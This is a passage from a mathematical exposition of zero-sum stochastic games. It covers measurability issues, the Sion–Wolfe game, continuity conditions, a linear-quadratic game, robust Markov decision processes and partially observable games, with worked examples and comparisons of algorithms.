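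In a game, T takes the supremum over v and then the infimum over u, so (TJ)(x) is below c if the supremum of H(x,u,v,J) over v is below c for some u. The pairs (x,u) for which this supremum is below c form the complement of an analytic set, and the states x where (TJ)(x) is below c are the projection of that complement onto the state space. By a 1938 result of Gödel, the usual axioms of set theory are consistent with some projection of this kind not being universally measurable. Nowak concludes in *Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Borel State Spaces* that TJ may not be universally measurable unless the cost satisfies some continuity condition. *Measurability of the value of a parametrized game* (2016) studies the same problem for a family of one-round games, where the usual axioms do not settle whether the upper value is always universally measurable.

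### When the best actions don't form a policy

We have already seen costs whose infimum no action attains. The infimum can also jump as the state changes, even if the cost is bounded and continuous. Suppose that in state x the minimizer can choose any real number u, and the cost is 1/(1+x²u²). If x is not 0, increasing |u| lowers the cost toward 0, but no u reaches it. If x = 0, the cost is 1 for every u. So the infimum jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. If u must lie in [−1, 1], both problems disappear, because u = 1 is optimal in every state and the minimum, 1/(1+x²), is continuous in x.

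Even if every state has a best action, choosing one in each state may not give a valid policy, because a policy must be a measurable function of the state. Suppose that each state is drawn uniformly from the interval [0,1] and that the minimizer's two actions always have the same cost, so either action is optimal in any single state. If the minimizer picks the first action on a set of states to which we can't assign a length, the probability that this action will occur in the next round is undefined. Expected costs that depend on the action, for instance because the maximizer reacts to it, are then undefined too. A measurable selection theorem gives conditions under which we can choose a best action in every state so that the resulting policy is measurable.

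We can't require the policy to be continuous as well. If the cost is −xu and u lies between −1 and 1, the minimizer must choose 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative. This policy is measurable, but no continuous policy is optimal.

### A one-round game without a value

Sion and Wolfe published a game in 1957 that has no value even when both players randomize. The minimizer picks u and the maximizer picks v, both between 0 and 1. The minimizer pays

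- 1 if u < v or u > v + ½,
- 0 if u = v or u = v + ½,
- −1 if v < u < v + ½.

The minimizer therefore wants to exceed v, but by less than ½. The lower value is 1/3 and the upper value is 3/7.

The maximizer can guarantee 1/3 by picking 0, 1/2 and 1 with equal probability. The expected payment is then 2/3 if u = 0 and 1/3 for every other u.

The maximizer can't guarantee more than 1/3. Suppose the minimizer knows the maximizer's probabilities, and let p be the probability that v is below ½. If p is at most 1/3, the minimizer picks u = 1 and pays at most p on average. If p is greater than 1/3, the minimizer picks u so close below ½ that v is below u with probability greater than 1/3. The payment is −1 in those cases and at most 1 otherwise, so the average is below 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

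The minimizer can keep the expected payment at or below 3/7 by picking 1/4 with probability 1/7, ½ with probability 2/7 and 1 with probability 4/7. To see that no other mixed action does better, let a be the probability that u is below ½, b the probability that u is at least ½ but below 1, and c the probability that u = 1. A maximizer who knows these probabilities has three replies to consider:

- v = 1 yields 1 − c, which is at least 3/7 unless c > 4/7.
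- If c > 4/7 and a ≤ 1/7, v = 0 yields at least c − a, which is more than 3/7.
- If c > 4/7 and a > 1/7, a v just below ½ yields nearly a − b + c. This equals 2(a+c) − 1, which is more than 2 · 5/7 − 1 = 3/7.

In both arguments, the player who knows the other's probabilities benefits from picking a number just below ½. The opponent can also put some probability on numbers close to ½, but the better-informed player can always pick one closer.

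If the players repeat this game forever with α = 0.9, the lower value is about 3.33 and the upper value is about 4.29. The gap between them is 1/(1−α) = 10 times the one-round gap of 2/21, the largest factor allowed by the bound in the section on who moves first.

The game has no value because of the cost assigned to ties. If u = v, raising u slightly lowers the cost from 0 to −1, so the cost is not lower semicontinuous in u. If every tie has cost −1 instead of 0, the cost becomes lower semicontinuous and the game has value 0. The minimizer then picks ½ or 1 with equal probability, and the maximizer picks 0 or 1 with equal probability. If every tie has cost 1, the value is 1, because the maximizer can always pick v = 1.

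Replacing the interval by a fine grid hides the problem, because every game on a finite grid has a value by von Neumann's theorem. Aspect and Ewerhart (2026), in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, computed these values for grids that divide the interval into n equal parts. The value is 2/5 for every even n from 4 up, and 3/7 for every odd n from 5 up. With odd n, no two grid points are exactly ½ apart, so one kind of tie disappears. They tried three ways of restoring it and got values of 2/5, 1/3 and 1/2. The value 1/2 exceeds even the upper value of the original game, although the altered payoffs approach the original ones as the grid gets finer.

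They also found that the lack of a value depends on the number ½ in the rules. If we replace it by any number between ½ and 1, the game has the value 1/3. With any number between 1/3 and ½, the value is ½.

### The conditions that repair the equation

In 1970, Maitra and Parthasarathy extended Shapley's theory to games whose states form a compact metric space. Nowak gives a version for more general state spaces. It assumes that

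- the players' action sets are compact and vary continuously with the state;
- the stage cost is bounded and continuous in x, u and v together;
- the transition law is weakly continuous, which means that the expected value of any bounded continuous function of the next state varies continuously with x, u and v.

Under these conditions, a discounted game has a continuous value function, which is the only bounded continuous solution of the Bellman equation. Both players also have optimal stationary policies that are Borel measurable.

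The proof starts from a bounded continuous function J. Weak continuity makes the expected future cost continuous, and the stage cost is also continuous, so H is continuous. The probability distributions over a compact action set form a compact, convex set, and the average of H is continuous and linear in each player's distribution. Sion's theorem therefore gives every one-round game a value, and compactness ensures that both players have optimal mixed actions.

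We also need TJ to be continuous so that we can apply T again. This follows from Berge's maximum theorem, which gives conditions under which the minimum of a continuous function f(x,u) over the actions u available in state x is continuous in x.

First, let uₙ be a best action in each state xₙ. By compactness, some subsequence of these actions converges to an action u, which is available in x because the action sets vary continuously. Along this subsequence, m(xₙ) converges to f(x,u), which is at least m(x). So the minimum at x can't be higher than the limit of the minima at nearby states.

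Second, take a best action u in state x. Because the action sets vary continuously, we can find an action uₙ available in each xₙ such that these actions converge to u. The costs f(xₙ,uₙ) then converge to m(x). Since m(xₙ) is no larger than f(xₙ,uₙ), no limit point of the minima m(xₙ) can exceed m(x).

The same theorem holds for maxima. Applying it first to the maximizer's choice and then to the minimizer's shows that TJ is continuous. Since a uniform limit of continuous functions is continuous, the bounded continuous functions form a complete space, and Banach's theorem gives a solution J* in that space. In each state, the optimal mixed actions form a nonempty compact set, and this set varies regularly enough with the state for a measurable selection theorem to give the two policies.

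If the maximizer sees u, as in minimax control against a disturbance, Berge's theorem and measurable selection are enough for the proof without Sion's theorem, and neither player has to randomize. González-Trejo, Hernández-Lerma and Hoyos-Reyes studied minimax control in 2003, using weighted norms to allow unbounded costs.

Bäuerle and Rieder (2016), in *Zero-Sum Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Games*, use the same kind of conditions for players who care about risk. They evaluate the total discounted cost R as (1/γ) ln E[exp(γR)], which for small γ is roughly the mean plus γ/2 times the variance. This is not a sum of expected stage costs, and Sion's theorem doesn't apply to it directly. They therefore work with E[exp(γR)] and multiply the transition probabilities by exp(γg(x,u,v)). The products no longer add up to 1, but the one-round expression is again linear in each player's probabilities. Discounting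 multiplies γ by α each round, so J must depend on the current γ as well as x.

### Continuity in the minimizer's action only

In many games, the stage cost jumps as the state changes, for instance when a machine breaks above a certain temperature. TJ may then be discontinuous. Nowak's approach in *Universally Measurable Strategies in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* requires continuity only in one player's action. For a discounted game with bounded measurable costs, it is enough that the minimizer's action sets are compact, that the stage cost is lower semicontinuous in u, and that the probability of every Borel set of next states is continuous in u.

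This condition on the transition law is stronger than weak continuity in u. For example, if the next state is u, the expected future cost is J(u), which is continuous in u if J is continuous but can jump if J does. The probability that the next state is 0 also jumps from 0 to 1 when u reaches 0. Adding noise with a continuous density to the next state would remove these jumps, because a small change in u would then change the probability of every set only slightly.

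Nowak keeps TJ measurable by first using a minimax theorem to exchange the infimum and the supremum, so that the infimum over the minimizer's mixed actions is taken first, inside the supremum. Continuity in u allows this infimum to be replaced by one over a countable list of mixed actions. If the cost is only lower semicontinuous, continuous costs can approximate it from below. Countable infima preserve the property that the set where a function exceeds c is analytic. The supremum over the maximizer's mixed actions then requires one more shadow, and the shadow of an analytic set is analytic. The proof thus avoids the step that caused the problem, taking the shadow of the complement of an analytic set.

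A function with this property is called upper semianalytic. The two sets of conditions lead to different results:

| | Continuity in x, u and v | Continuity in u only |
|---|---|---|
| Compact action sets | Both players | Minimizer |
| Stage cost | Continuous | Measurable, lower semicontinuous in u |
| Transition law | Weakly continuous | Probability of every Borel set continuous in u |
| Value function | Continuous | Upper semianalytic |
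| Minimizer's policy | Optimal, Borel measurable | Optimal, universally measurable |
| Maximizer's policy | Optimal, Borel measurable | ε-optimal, universally measurable |

In the right-hand column, the maximizer has only an ε-optimal policy because we assume nothing that would guarantee a best action.

### Games that either player can stop

*Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting* (Feng and Guo, 2026) combines compact action sets with a contraction in a weighted norm. In the paper's game, both players first decide independently whether to stop. If the maximizer stops, the minimizer pays F(x) and the game ends, even if the minimizer stops too. If only the minimizer stops, the payment is C(x). If both continue, they choose actions in secret, the minimizer pays the stage cost, and the state changes. The game also ends, without further payment,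 when it reaches a given set of failure states.

The discount factor α(x) depends on the state. A cost in round t is therefore multiplied by α(x₀)α(x₁)…α(xₜ₋₁), and the players influence this product through the states they visit. Feng and Guo give the example of a firm whose financing cost depends on its cash reserves.

Write val H(x,J) for the value of the one-round game with mixed actions, where H now uses α(x). Outside the failure states, the Bellman operator is

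(TJ)(x) = max{ F(x), min{ C(x), val H(x,J) } }.

The minimizer stops if C(x) is less than the value of continuing, so the value is at most C(x) when the maximizer doesn't stop. The maximizer can always stop and receive F(x), so the value is at least F(x). The maximum is on the outside because the payoff is F(x) when both players stop.

Feng and Guo make these assumptions:

- The states are countable, and the discount factors are at most some ᾱ < 1.
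- There are a weight ξ(x) ≥ 1 and a number m with 1 ≤ m < 1/ᾱ such that the expected weight of the next state is never more than mξ(x). The stage cost, F(x) and C(x) are all at most a constant times ξ(x) in size.
- The action sets are compact. In each state, the stage cost, the probability of each next state and the expected weight of the next state are continuous in the actions.

Because the states are countable, every function of the state is measurable. Only the actions can form a continuum, so the theorem avoids the hardest measurability problems.

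Applying the same cap and floor to two numbers can't move them further apart. T is therefore a contraction with factor κ = ᾱm in the weighted norm, just as it would be without stopping, and it has one fixed point J*. Feng and Guo prove that J* is the value of the game and that both players have equilibrium policies. The maximizer stops at the first state where J*(x) = F(x), and the minimizer stops at the first state where J*(x) ≥ C(x). Until one of them stops, both play the optimal mixed actions of the one-round game.

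For example, suppose the players play the matching game in secret with α = 0.9, but the game continues after every round unless someone stops. The average cost per round is 0.5, so without stopping the value is 0.5/(1−0.9) = 5. If F = 1 and C = 3, the minimizer stops immediately and the value is 3, because playing one more round first would raise it to 0.5 + 0.9 · 3 = 3.2. If F = 1 and C = 6, neither player stops and the value remains 5. If F = 5.5 and C = 6, the maximizer stops immediately and the value is 5.5.

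Applying T repeatedly to F gives functions Jₙ that increase toward J*. The usual error bound based on the last step holds in the weighted norm, with κ in place of α. If F and C differ in only finitely many states, Feng and Guo obtain a bound that holds uniformly in all states, with ᾱ in place of κ. Where F and C agree, J* equals their common value, so there is no error.

### The linear-quadratic game

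Some games with unbounded states and actions have an explicit solution. Let the state x be a real number, such as the distance of a machine from its target position. The minimizer chooses a correction u, the maximizer sees it and chooses a disturbance v, and the next state is x + u + v. Control engineers usually write w for the disturbance. The stage cost is

x² + u² − gv²,

where g is now a positive number, the price that the maximizer pays for disturbances. There is no discounting, and u and v can be any real numbers.

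We guess that J*(x) = Px² for some P > 0. The maximizer then chooses v to maximize

x² + u² − gv² + P(x+u+v)².

The coefficient of v² is P − g. If P < g, the expression has a maximum, and setting its derivative to zero gives

v = P(x+u)/(g−P).

Substituting this v leaves the minimizer with

x² + u² + M(x+u)², where M = gP/(g−P).

The best correction is u = −Mx/(1+M), and the minimum is x² + Mx²/(1+M). For this to equal Px², we need P = 1 + M/(1+M). Since 1/M = 1/P − 1/g,

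M/(1+M) = 1/(1 + 1/P − 1/g) = P/(1+θP), where θ = 1 − 1/g.

The Bellman equation for the whole function has therefore become an equation for one number, called a Riccati equation:

P = 1 + P/(1+θP).

Multiplying out gives θP² − θP − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is

P = (1 + √(1 + 4/θ))/2.

The policies follow from P. The correction is u = −(P−1)x, because M/(1+M) = P − 1. Substituting it into the formula for v gives v = P(2−P)x/(g−P). For g = 4, θ is 3/4 and P is about 1.758, so

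u ≈ −0.758x and v ≈ 0.190x.

If the machine starts at x = 10, the minimizer chooses u = −7.58 and the maximizer chooses v = 1.90. The first round's cost is about 143.1, and the next state is 4.31. The remaining cost is about 1.758 · 4.31² = 32.7, so the total is 175.8, which matches Px².

A higher price for disturbances lowers the total cost and lets the minimizer use smaller corrections:

| g | P | u/x | v/x | Next state/x |
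|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.823 | −0.823 | 0.274 | 0.451 |
| 4 | 1.758 | −0.758 | 0.190 | 0.431 |
| 10 | 1.667 | −0.667 | 0.067 | 0.400 |
| No disturbance | 1.618 | −0.618 | 0 | 0.382 |

The contraction proof for bounded costs does not cover this game because the costs are unbounded, there is no discounting, and the action sets are not compact. Using the weight 1 + x² does not restore the contraction, because the players can move the state arbitrarily far in one round, so the weight can grow by any factor.

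The Bellman equation has another solution here, which comes from the negative root of the quadratic equation for P. For g = 4, this solution is about −0.758x². It can't be the value of the game, because the maximizer can keep the total cost nonnegative by choosing v = 0 in every round. The policies for this solution multiply the state by about 2.32 in each round, whereas those for P = 1.758 bring it toward 0.

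We can show directly that the value is Px², where P = 1.758, by adding up the costs, as in the discounted case. Let xₖ be the state after k rounds. If the minimizer uses u = −0.758x, the first k rounds cost at most Px² − Pxₖ². Since Pxₖ² is never negative, the total cost never exceeds Px².

If the maximizer uses v = 0.190x, the total cost over the first k rounds is at least Px² − Pxₖ². If xₖ goes to 0, this bound approaches Px². If it does not, the total cost is infinite, because each stage cost is at least x² − 4(0.190x)², or about 0.86x². Either way, the maximizer receives at least Px². The two policies are therefore an equilibrium, and the maximizer doesn't need to see u to achieve the value.

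### How cheap disturbances can be

The derivation assumed that P < g. As g falls, P rises, and the two meet when P = g satisfies the equation P² − P = 1/θ:

g(g−1) = g/(g−1), or (g−1)² = 1.

The only positive solution is g = 2. For smaller g, the maximizer can force an unlimited cost. For example, when g = 1.5, the value with one round left is x², because both players choose 0. With two rounds left, it is 1.75x², since 1 + 1/(1+1/3) = 1.75. With three rounds left, a large disturbance v subtracts 1.5v² from the stage cost but raises the future cost by about 1.75v². The maximizer can make the net increase as large as desired and then choose v = 0 forever, after which no stage cost is negative.

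The same happens for every g below 2, although the game may need more rounds. At g = 2, the value is still finite. The v² terms cancel, leaving 4(x+u)v, so the minimizer must choose u = −x to prevent the maximizer from making this term arbitrarily large. The value is then 2x².

This limit depends on the order of moves. If the minimizer sees v before choosing u, it can offset part of the disturbance, and the lower value is finite for every g > 1. For g = 1.5, the lower value is about 2.303x² and the upper value is infinite. If the players choose in secret, the limit is again 2, because the maximizer can toss a coin to choose between a large disturbance and its negative, and the minimizer can't offset either.

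In continuous time, the players adjust their actions at every instant instead of once per round. Wu, Zhu and Su (*Critic-Free Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Zero-Sum Games*, 2026) study linear systems with several state variables, where P is a matrix. The Riccati equation can again have several solutions. They select a stabilizing solution, whose policies bring the state back to 0, and require the penalty weight on disturbances to be above a threshold.

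For the continuous-time version of our example, in which the state changes at rate u + v, their Riccati equation becomes

1 − P² + P²/g = 0,

so P = 1/√θ, and the price only has to exceed 1. We can see why by letting each round last a short time h. A disturbance v then costs the maximizer ghv² but moves the state by only hv, which adds about Ph²v² to the future cost. The condition P < g becomes hP < g, which always holds once the rounds are short enough.

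## What the state must contain for the equation to hold

The proof that J* is the value of the game assumed that in each round the maximizer could choose any v in V(x), whatever it had chosen before, and that both players knew the state x.

If the maximizer's earlier choices restrict its later ones, the minimizer's guarantee still holds because it covers every v in V(x), including those that remain. The maximizer's guarantee may fail because it requires a nearly best v in every round, and that v may no longer be available, so J* may be too high. If the minimizer doesn't know x, it can't play μ*(x), and J* may be too low. Redefining the state fixes both problems, but the new state can be much larger.

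### Nature as the maximizer

In a robust Markov decision problem, a single decision maker knows the states, actions and stage costs, but knows only that the transition probabilities belong to a set P. It wants the policy with the lowest expected total cost under the worst member of P. This is a zero-sum game in which nature is the maximizer.

The set P can come from data. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use a record of past states and actions to construct a region that contains the true parameters with, say, 95% probability. They then look for the policy with the best worst case over that region. If the region contains the true parameters, the policy's expected cost can't exceed the computed worst case.

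Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, which became a journal article in 2005, proved that the main results of dynamic programming carry over if P is rectangular. In Iyengar's version, each pair of a state x and an action u has its own set P(x,u) of possible distributions for the next state, and nature chooses from each set independently. The Bellman equation is then

J(x) = min over u of max over p in P(x,u) of [ g(x,u) + α Σ_y p(y) J(y) ].

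This is the usual minimax equation, with a probability distribution as the maximizer's action, so the contraction proof applies unchanged.

A weaker condition is rectangularity per state. In each state, nature chooses a whole table of transition probabilities, with one row for each of the minimizer's actions, from a set P(x). Its choices in different states are independent, but the rows of one table may be linked. The minimizer may now benefit from randomizing, so u is a mixed action:

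J(x) = min over u of max over p in P(x) of Σ_i u_i [ g(x,i) + α Σ_y p(y | i) J(y) ].

Here nature knows the probabilities u_i but not which action the minimizer draws.

An example adapted from Grand-Clément (2026), lecture notes also titled *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows how much the link between rows can matter. From a start state, the minimizer moves to either a bad state, which costs 1, or a good state, which costs nothing, and then returns to the start. Action 1 leads to the bad state with probability p and action 2 with probability 1−p, where p can be anything from 0 to 1. A minimizer who picks each action with probability 1/2 reaches the bad state half the time, whatever p is. With α = 0.9, the total discounted cost is ½(0.9 + 0.9³ + …), or about 2.37. Under rectangularity per state-action pair, nature could make both actions lead to the bad state for certain, raising the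 total to about 4.74.

### An unknown that nature fixes once

Neither kind of rectangularity holds if the same unknown affects several states. Suppose a driver can either cross two bridges or take a ferry that avoids both and costs 1.5. One of the bridges charges a toll of 1, but the driver doesn't know which. Let p be 1 if it is the first bridge and 0 if it is the second. The driver pays p at the first bridge and 1−p at the second. There is no discounting, so the bridges cost 1 in total in either case, and the driver should take them rather than the ferry.

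Solving the Bellman equation backward gives a different answer. At the second bridge the worst p is 0, and the cost is 1. At the first bridge the worst p is 1, which adds 1, so the bridges appear to cost 2. A driver who relies on this calculation takes the ferry and pays 0.5 more than the bridges could cost.

The error comes from using p = 1 at one bridge and p = 0 at the other. It would remain even if p could take any value between 0 and 1, for instance because the two bridges share the toll. The true total would still be 1, and the equation would still give 2.

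For any compact, convex set P, the Bellman operator is a contraction, so it has a fixed point. Grand-Clément proves that this fixed point gives the true worst-case value for all stage costs, starting distributions and discount factors only if P is rectangular per state. The equation uses the worst p for each state separately, so it is exact for all these problems only if, in each one, a single member of P is worst in every state at once. For the bridges, no such member exists.

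A set that isn't rectangular may still give the right answer in some problems. If the ferry cost 0.5, for example, the driver would correctly choose it despite overestimating the cost of the bridges.

### Adding what the minimizer has learned

After the first bridge, the driver knows p. We can therefore split the state "at the second bridge" into two states, one for each value of p. Crossing costs 1 if p = 0 and nothing if p = 1. At the start, the cost of taking the bridges is now

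max over p of [ p + (1−p) ] = 1,

and the equation correctly favors them over the ferry. Nature's options still depend on the past, but the state now contains the relevant part of it.

In general, the new state consists of x and the values that the unknown quantities can still take. The number of states can grow quickly. For example, the minimizer might discover ten unknowns one at a time, each of which is 0 or 1. Each unknown is then known to be 0, known to be 1 or not yet known, so every original state becomes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states.

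Often the minimizer sees only random outcomes that depend on p. Suppose that in the example with the good and bad states, p is either 0.2 or 0.8. No number of visits rules out either value. But if action 1 leads to the bad state once, the odds of 0.8 against 0.2 rise by a factor of four, so the state has to include weights on the two values. For any given starting weights, the minimizer faces an ordinary problem with a hidden quantity, and a Bellman equation on pairs of x and the current weights solves it. By the minimax theorem, the worst-case value is the maximum of these solutions over the starting weights. This doesn't make the computation easy. Grand-Clément notes that finding the best history-dependent policy can be NP-hard even with only two candidate sets of transition probabilities. (A fast general method for an NP-hard problem would also solve a large class of problems for which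 nobody knows one.)

### When learning pays

Suppose that p in that example must be 0 or 1 and that nature fixes it forever. Only the start state has uncertain transitions, so P is rectangular per state. The Bellman equation again gives 2.37, because nature's best reply to any mixed action was already p = 0 or p = 1. But the minimizer can do far better by learning p. In Grand-Clément's solution, the minimizer chooses at random in the first round, sees where the action leads, and avoids the bad state from then on, for an expected total of 0.9 · ½ = 0.45.

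If nature can also choose p = 1/2, learning p is useless because both actions are then equally bad, which is why the equation held when p could be anything from 0 to 1. Rectangularity per state removes the links between states, but a minimizer who returns to the same state may still learn something if nature's set of choices there isn't convex.

Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which combinations of players admit the equation. The minimizer and nature may each use a stationary policy, a Markov policy, which also depends on the round number, or a history-dependent policy. That makes nine combinations for each kind of set:

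| Nature chooses separately for each | The minimizer may randomize | When the equation holds in general |
|---|---|---|
| State-action pair | Yes or no | Always |
| State, from a convex set | Yes | Always |
| State, from a nonconvex set | Yes | Unless nature's policy is stationary and the minimizer's need not be |
| State | No | If nature's policy can use at least as much of the past as the minimizer's |

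Wang and colleagues credit several of the cases in the first row to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), and the case of a convex set, a stationary nature and a history-dependent minimizer to Wiesemann and colleagues. The counterexamples all work in roughly the same way: the minimizer tries out actions to learn about nature's policy, then uses what it has learned. Wang and colleagues also construct a learning policy for a stationary nature. Its performance approaches the optimum as α approaches 1 and the early rounds spent learning matter less.

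If nature can choose again in every round, what the minimizer learned in earlier rounds no longer helps. Grand-Clément shows that the timing of nature's choice then determines which equation is exact, even if the original P isn't rectangular. The equation per state-action pair is exact if nature chooses after seeing the state and the action. The equation per state is exact if nature sees the state but must choose before the minimizer draws an action. In the bridge example, 2 is therefore the correct worst case if the toll collector can drive ahead to the second bridge. If nature must choose before it sees the state, links between states still matter.

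### Is rectangularity too cautious?

Without rectangularity, even computing the worst-case cost of one fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément proves this with a network of n towns. The minimizer has no decisions to make and receives 1 whenever play visits the home town. Nature chooses the probabilities of moving along each road, but the probabilities of arriving in each town must add up to 1, which links its choices in different towns. Nature tries to make visits home rare, and it can limit them to one every n rounds if and only if some round trip passes through every town exactly once. Computing the worst case would therefore reveal whether such a trip exists, which is a well-known NP-hard problem. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that even approximating the worst-case cost is NP-hard for general sets.

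If the uncertainty set is compact, convex and rectangular per state, a single stationary policy is optimal from every starting state. The problem is then so similar to a Markov game that Badger and colleagues use the same form of policy iteration for both.

The main objection is that realistic uncertainty sets are often not rectangular. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) gives joint confidence regions and nonlinear factor models as examples. We can always enlarge such a set until it is rectangular, and the resulting policy's guarantee is still valid, but it may be much weaker than necessary.

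For example, suppose play passes once through each of 100 states, and state i adds a loss of 1 with an unknown probability pᵢ. Each pᵢ is estimated to be 0.1, so the expected total loss is 10. If the data limit the errors jointly, so that Σᵢ(pᵢ − 0.1)² ≤ 0.01, the worst case is pᵢ = 0.11 in every state, for an expected total of 11. But any single pᵢ could be as high as 0.2 if the others equal 0.1, so the smallest rectangular set containing this region allows 0.2 in all 100 states at once, which raises the worst-case expected total to 20.

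Rectangularity per state-action pair is the most cautious of the usual assumptions, and rectangularity per state removes some of the excess caution. An alternative, r-rectangularity, builds the transition probabilities from r underlying factors. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* points out that neither r-rectangularity nor rectangularity per state is a special case of the other.

The source of the uncertainty determines whether the extra caution is justified. If weather or demand can change between visits, it may be reasonable to let nature choose again. If the unknown is a fixed property of a machine, the rectangular model protects against combinations of values that can't occur.

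### An opponent and uncertain transitions together

In October 2026, Zhou and Wei (2026), in *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, studied games in which the players face both an opponent and uncertain transitions. Their games last a fixed number of rounds without discounting. Nature sides with one of the players, which in our notation is the maximizer. With P(x,i,j) for the set of possible distributions after row i and column j, the Q-factors satisfy

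Qₜ(x,i,j) = a_ij(x) + max over p in P(x,i,j) of Σ_y p(y) val[Qₜ₊₁(y)].

The players still solve a matrix game in each state, but each entry now includes the worst-case future cost. A radius σ controls the size of the sets, and σ = 0 gives an ordinary Markov game.

In the matching game with secret picks, suppose that the probability of continuing after a match can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Nature chooses 0.6, so the equation is J = (1 + 0.6J)/2 and the value rises from 0.667 to 0.714.

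Zhou and Wei stress that both players must evaluate the game with the same worst case. If the maximizer assumed the worst case for itself, it would use a continuation probability of 0.4 and expect only 0.625, while the minimizer would still plan for a loss of 0.714. The players would then have different objectives, and the game would no longer be zero-sum.

### Players with private information

So far, both players have known the state. In a zero-sum partially observable stochastic game (zs-POSG), each player instead receives private signals about a hidden state, as in poker, where players see only their own cards. A player's private history consists of its own past actions and signals.

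Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022), in *HSVI Can Solve Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, use a two-round coin game to illustrate the difficulty. The maximizer secretly chooses heads or tails in round one, and the minimizer chooses in round two. The minimizer pays 1 if the choices match and receives 1 if they differ. The value is 0, since each player can choose at random.

The physical state in round two is the side that the maximizer chose. If we apply the Bellman equation to this state, the minimizer picks the opposite side in each state and receives 1. The equation therefore gives a value of −1 for the maximizer, which is too low because the minimizer doesn't know the state.

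A player's own history can't replace the physical state, because the expected cost also depends on what the opponent has seen and how the opponent reacts to it. The two histories together would be enough to predict what happens next, but neither player knows both. In games where all actions are public and the players receive the same signals, they have a common belief about the hidden state, and this belief can serve as the state. *On Bellman's Optimality Principle for zs-POSGs* (Buffet, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2020) lists several such special cases before turning to the general one.

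### Occupancy states

The general case can be analyzed from the viewpoint of a planner who chooses rules for both players before the game starts. The planner doesn't know what will happen but can calculate the probability of each possibility. An occupancy state o is a probability distribution over hidden states and pairs of private histories, given the rules used so far.

In each round, a decision rule μ gives the minimizer a mixed action for every private history h, and a rule ν does the same for the maximizer and its history h′. Suppose that the players draw u and v and then receive the signals z and z′, while the hidden state changes from x to y. The next occupancy state is

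o⁺(y, huz, h′vz′) = μ(u | h) ν(v | h′) Σₓ p(y,z,z′ | x,u,v) o(x,h,h′),

where huz is the history h followed by u and z. Given o and the two rules, there is only one possible next occupancy state. If g(o,μ,ν) is the expected stage cost, the Bellman equation is

Jₜ(o) = min over μ of max over ν of [ g(o,μ,ν) + α Jₜ₊₁(o⁺) ].

In the coin game, the probability q that the maximizer chooses heads describes the occupancy state in round two. If the minimizer chooses heads with probability r, the expected cost is (2q−1)(2r−1), and its minimum over r is −|2q−1|. The maximizer therefore chooses q = 1/2 in round one, and the equation gives the correct value, 0.

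Buffet and colleagues proved that swapping the order of the minimum and the maximum in this equation doesn't change its value. They couldn't apply von Neumann's theorem directly to the decision rules of one round, because the future cost may not be convex in one rule and concave in the other. Instead, they used probability distributions over complete plans for the game, for which the expected cost is linear, and then translated the result back to decision rules.

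They also showed that the values of two occupancy states differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them, so a bound at one state gives bounds at nearby states. Their algorithm maintains upper and lower bounds on the value, tightens them along simulated courses of play, and reaches any desired accuracy in finite time. The paper has no experiments.

In their reformulated game, both players know the occupancy state because the decision rules are public. Real opponents have reason to hide their rules. Delage and colleagues proved the equation without this assumption, but the problem of finding safe policies remains. In the coin game, if q = 1/2, every r, including "always heads", is optimal in round two. But a maximizer who expects "always heads" chooses heads in round one and receives 1. Joining optimal rules for successive rounds may therefore produce a policy that an opponent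 can exploit.

Their algorithm avoids this by storing a complete plan with each bound. The plan for an upper bound lets the minimizer guarantee that bound against every maximizer policy, and the plan for a lower bound does the same for the maximizer. In the coin game, "always heads" guarantees only a cost of at most 1, whereas choosing at random guarantees 0. Once the bounds for the start of the game are within ε of each other, neither player can gain more than ε by deviating from their plan.

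### Updating one player at a time

The equation still takes a lot of computation to solve because there are so many decision rules. With two actions and two signals, a player has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible private histories after five rounds, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ deterministic rules for the next round. A 2025 method by Escudie, Sabatelli, Buffet and Dibangoye avoids listing these rules, but each update requires solving one large linear program.

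*An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, ICML 2026) splits the update into two steps, in which the planner chooses the maximizer's rule and then the minimizer's. Between the steps, the occupancy state also includes the probabilities of the maximizer's actions. The players still act simultaneously, because the minimizer's rule can depend only on the minimizer's own history. Bertsekas's two-step equation for Markov games uses the same idea, with the roles reversed.

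Once the maximizer's plan is fixed, the minimizer can find its best response separately for each of its private histories. The algorithm stores these responses as lists of linear functions and reuses them in later updates. It then needs only smaller linear programs, whose size grows polynomially with the number of histories and stored functions.

Escudie and colleagues compared the two methods on standard test games. Exploitability measures how far a policy's worst case falls short of optimal play.

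| Game and number of rounds | Time, 2025 method | Time, two-step method | Exploitability, 2025 method | Exploitability, two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Tiger, 10 | 7,648 s | 287 s | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| MABC, 7 | 3,298 s | 178 s | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Recycling, 10 | 23,798 s | 1,616 s | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Competitive Tiger, 7 | 1,685 s | 450 s | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Recycling, 3 | 5 s | 27 s | 0.00 | 0.00 |

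The largest speedup was 26.6 times, for ten rounds of Adversarial Tiger. The two-step method also finished several longer games on which the 2025 method ran out of time, although its exploitability reached 0.18 in the longest, which had 14 rounds. It was slower on some short games. Escudie and colleagues write that its exploitability was never higher than that of the 2025 method, but in their own results for Competitive Tiger with four, five and seven rounds, it was higher by 0.01 to 0.02.

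The algorithm of Delage and colleagues took 500 seconds to solve three rounds of Adversarial Tiger and ran out of time with four. The two-step method took 0.15 seconds for three rounds and 10 seconds for four. A basic version of CFR+, which improves both players' policies through repeated play and doesn't use a Bellman equation, was faster than the two-step method on several short games. On four rounds of MABC, for example, it took 4 seconds and the two-step method took 15. CFR+ ran out of memory on the longer games.

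## Games without discounting

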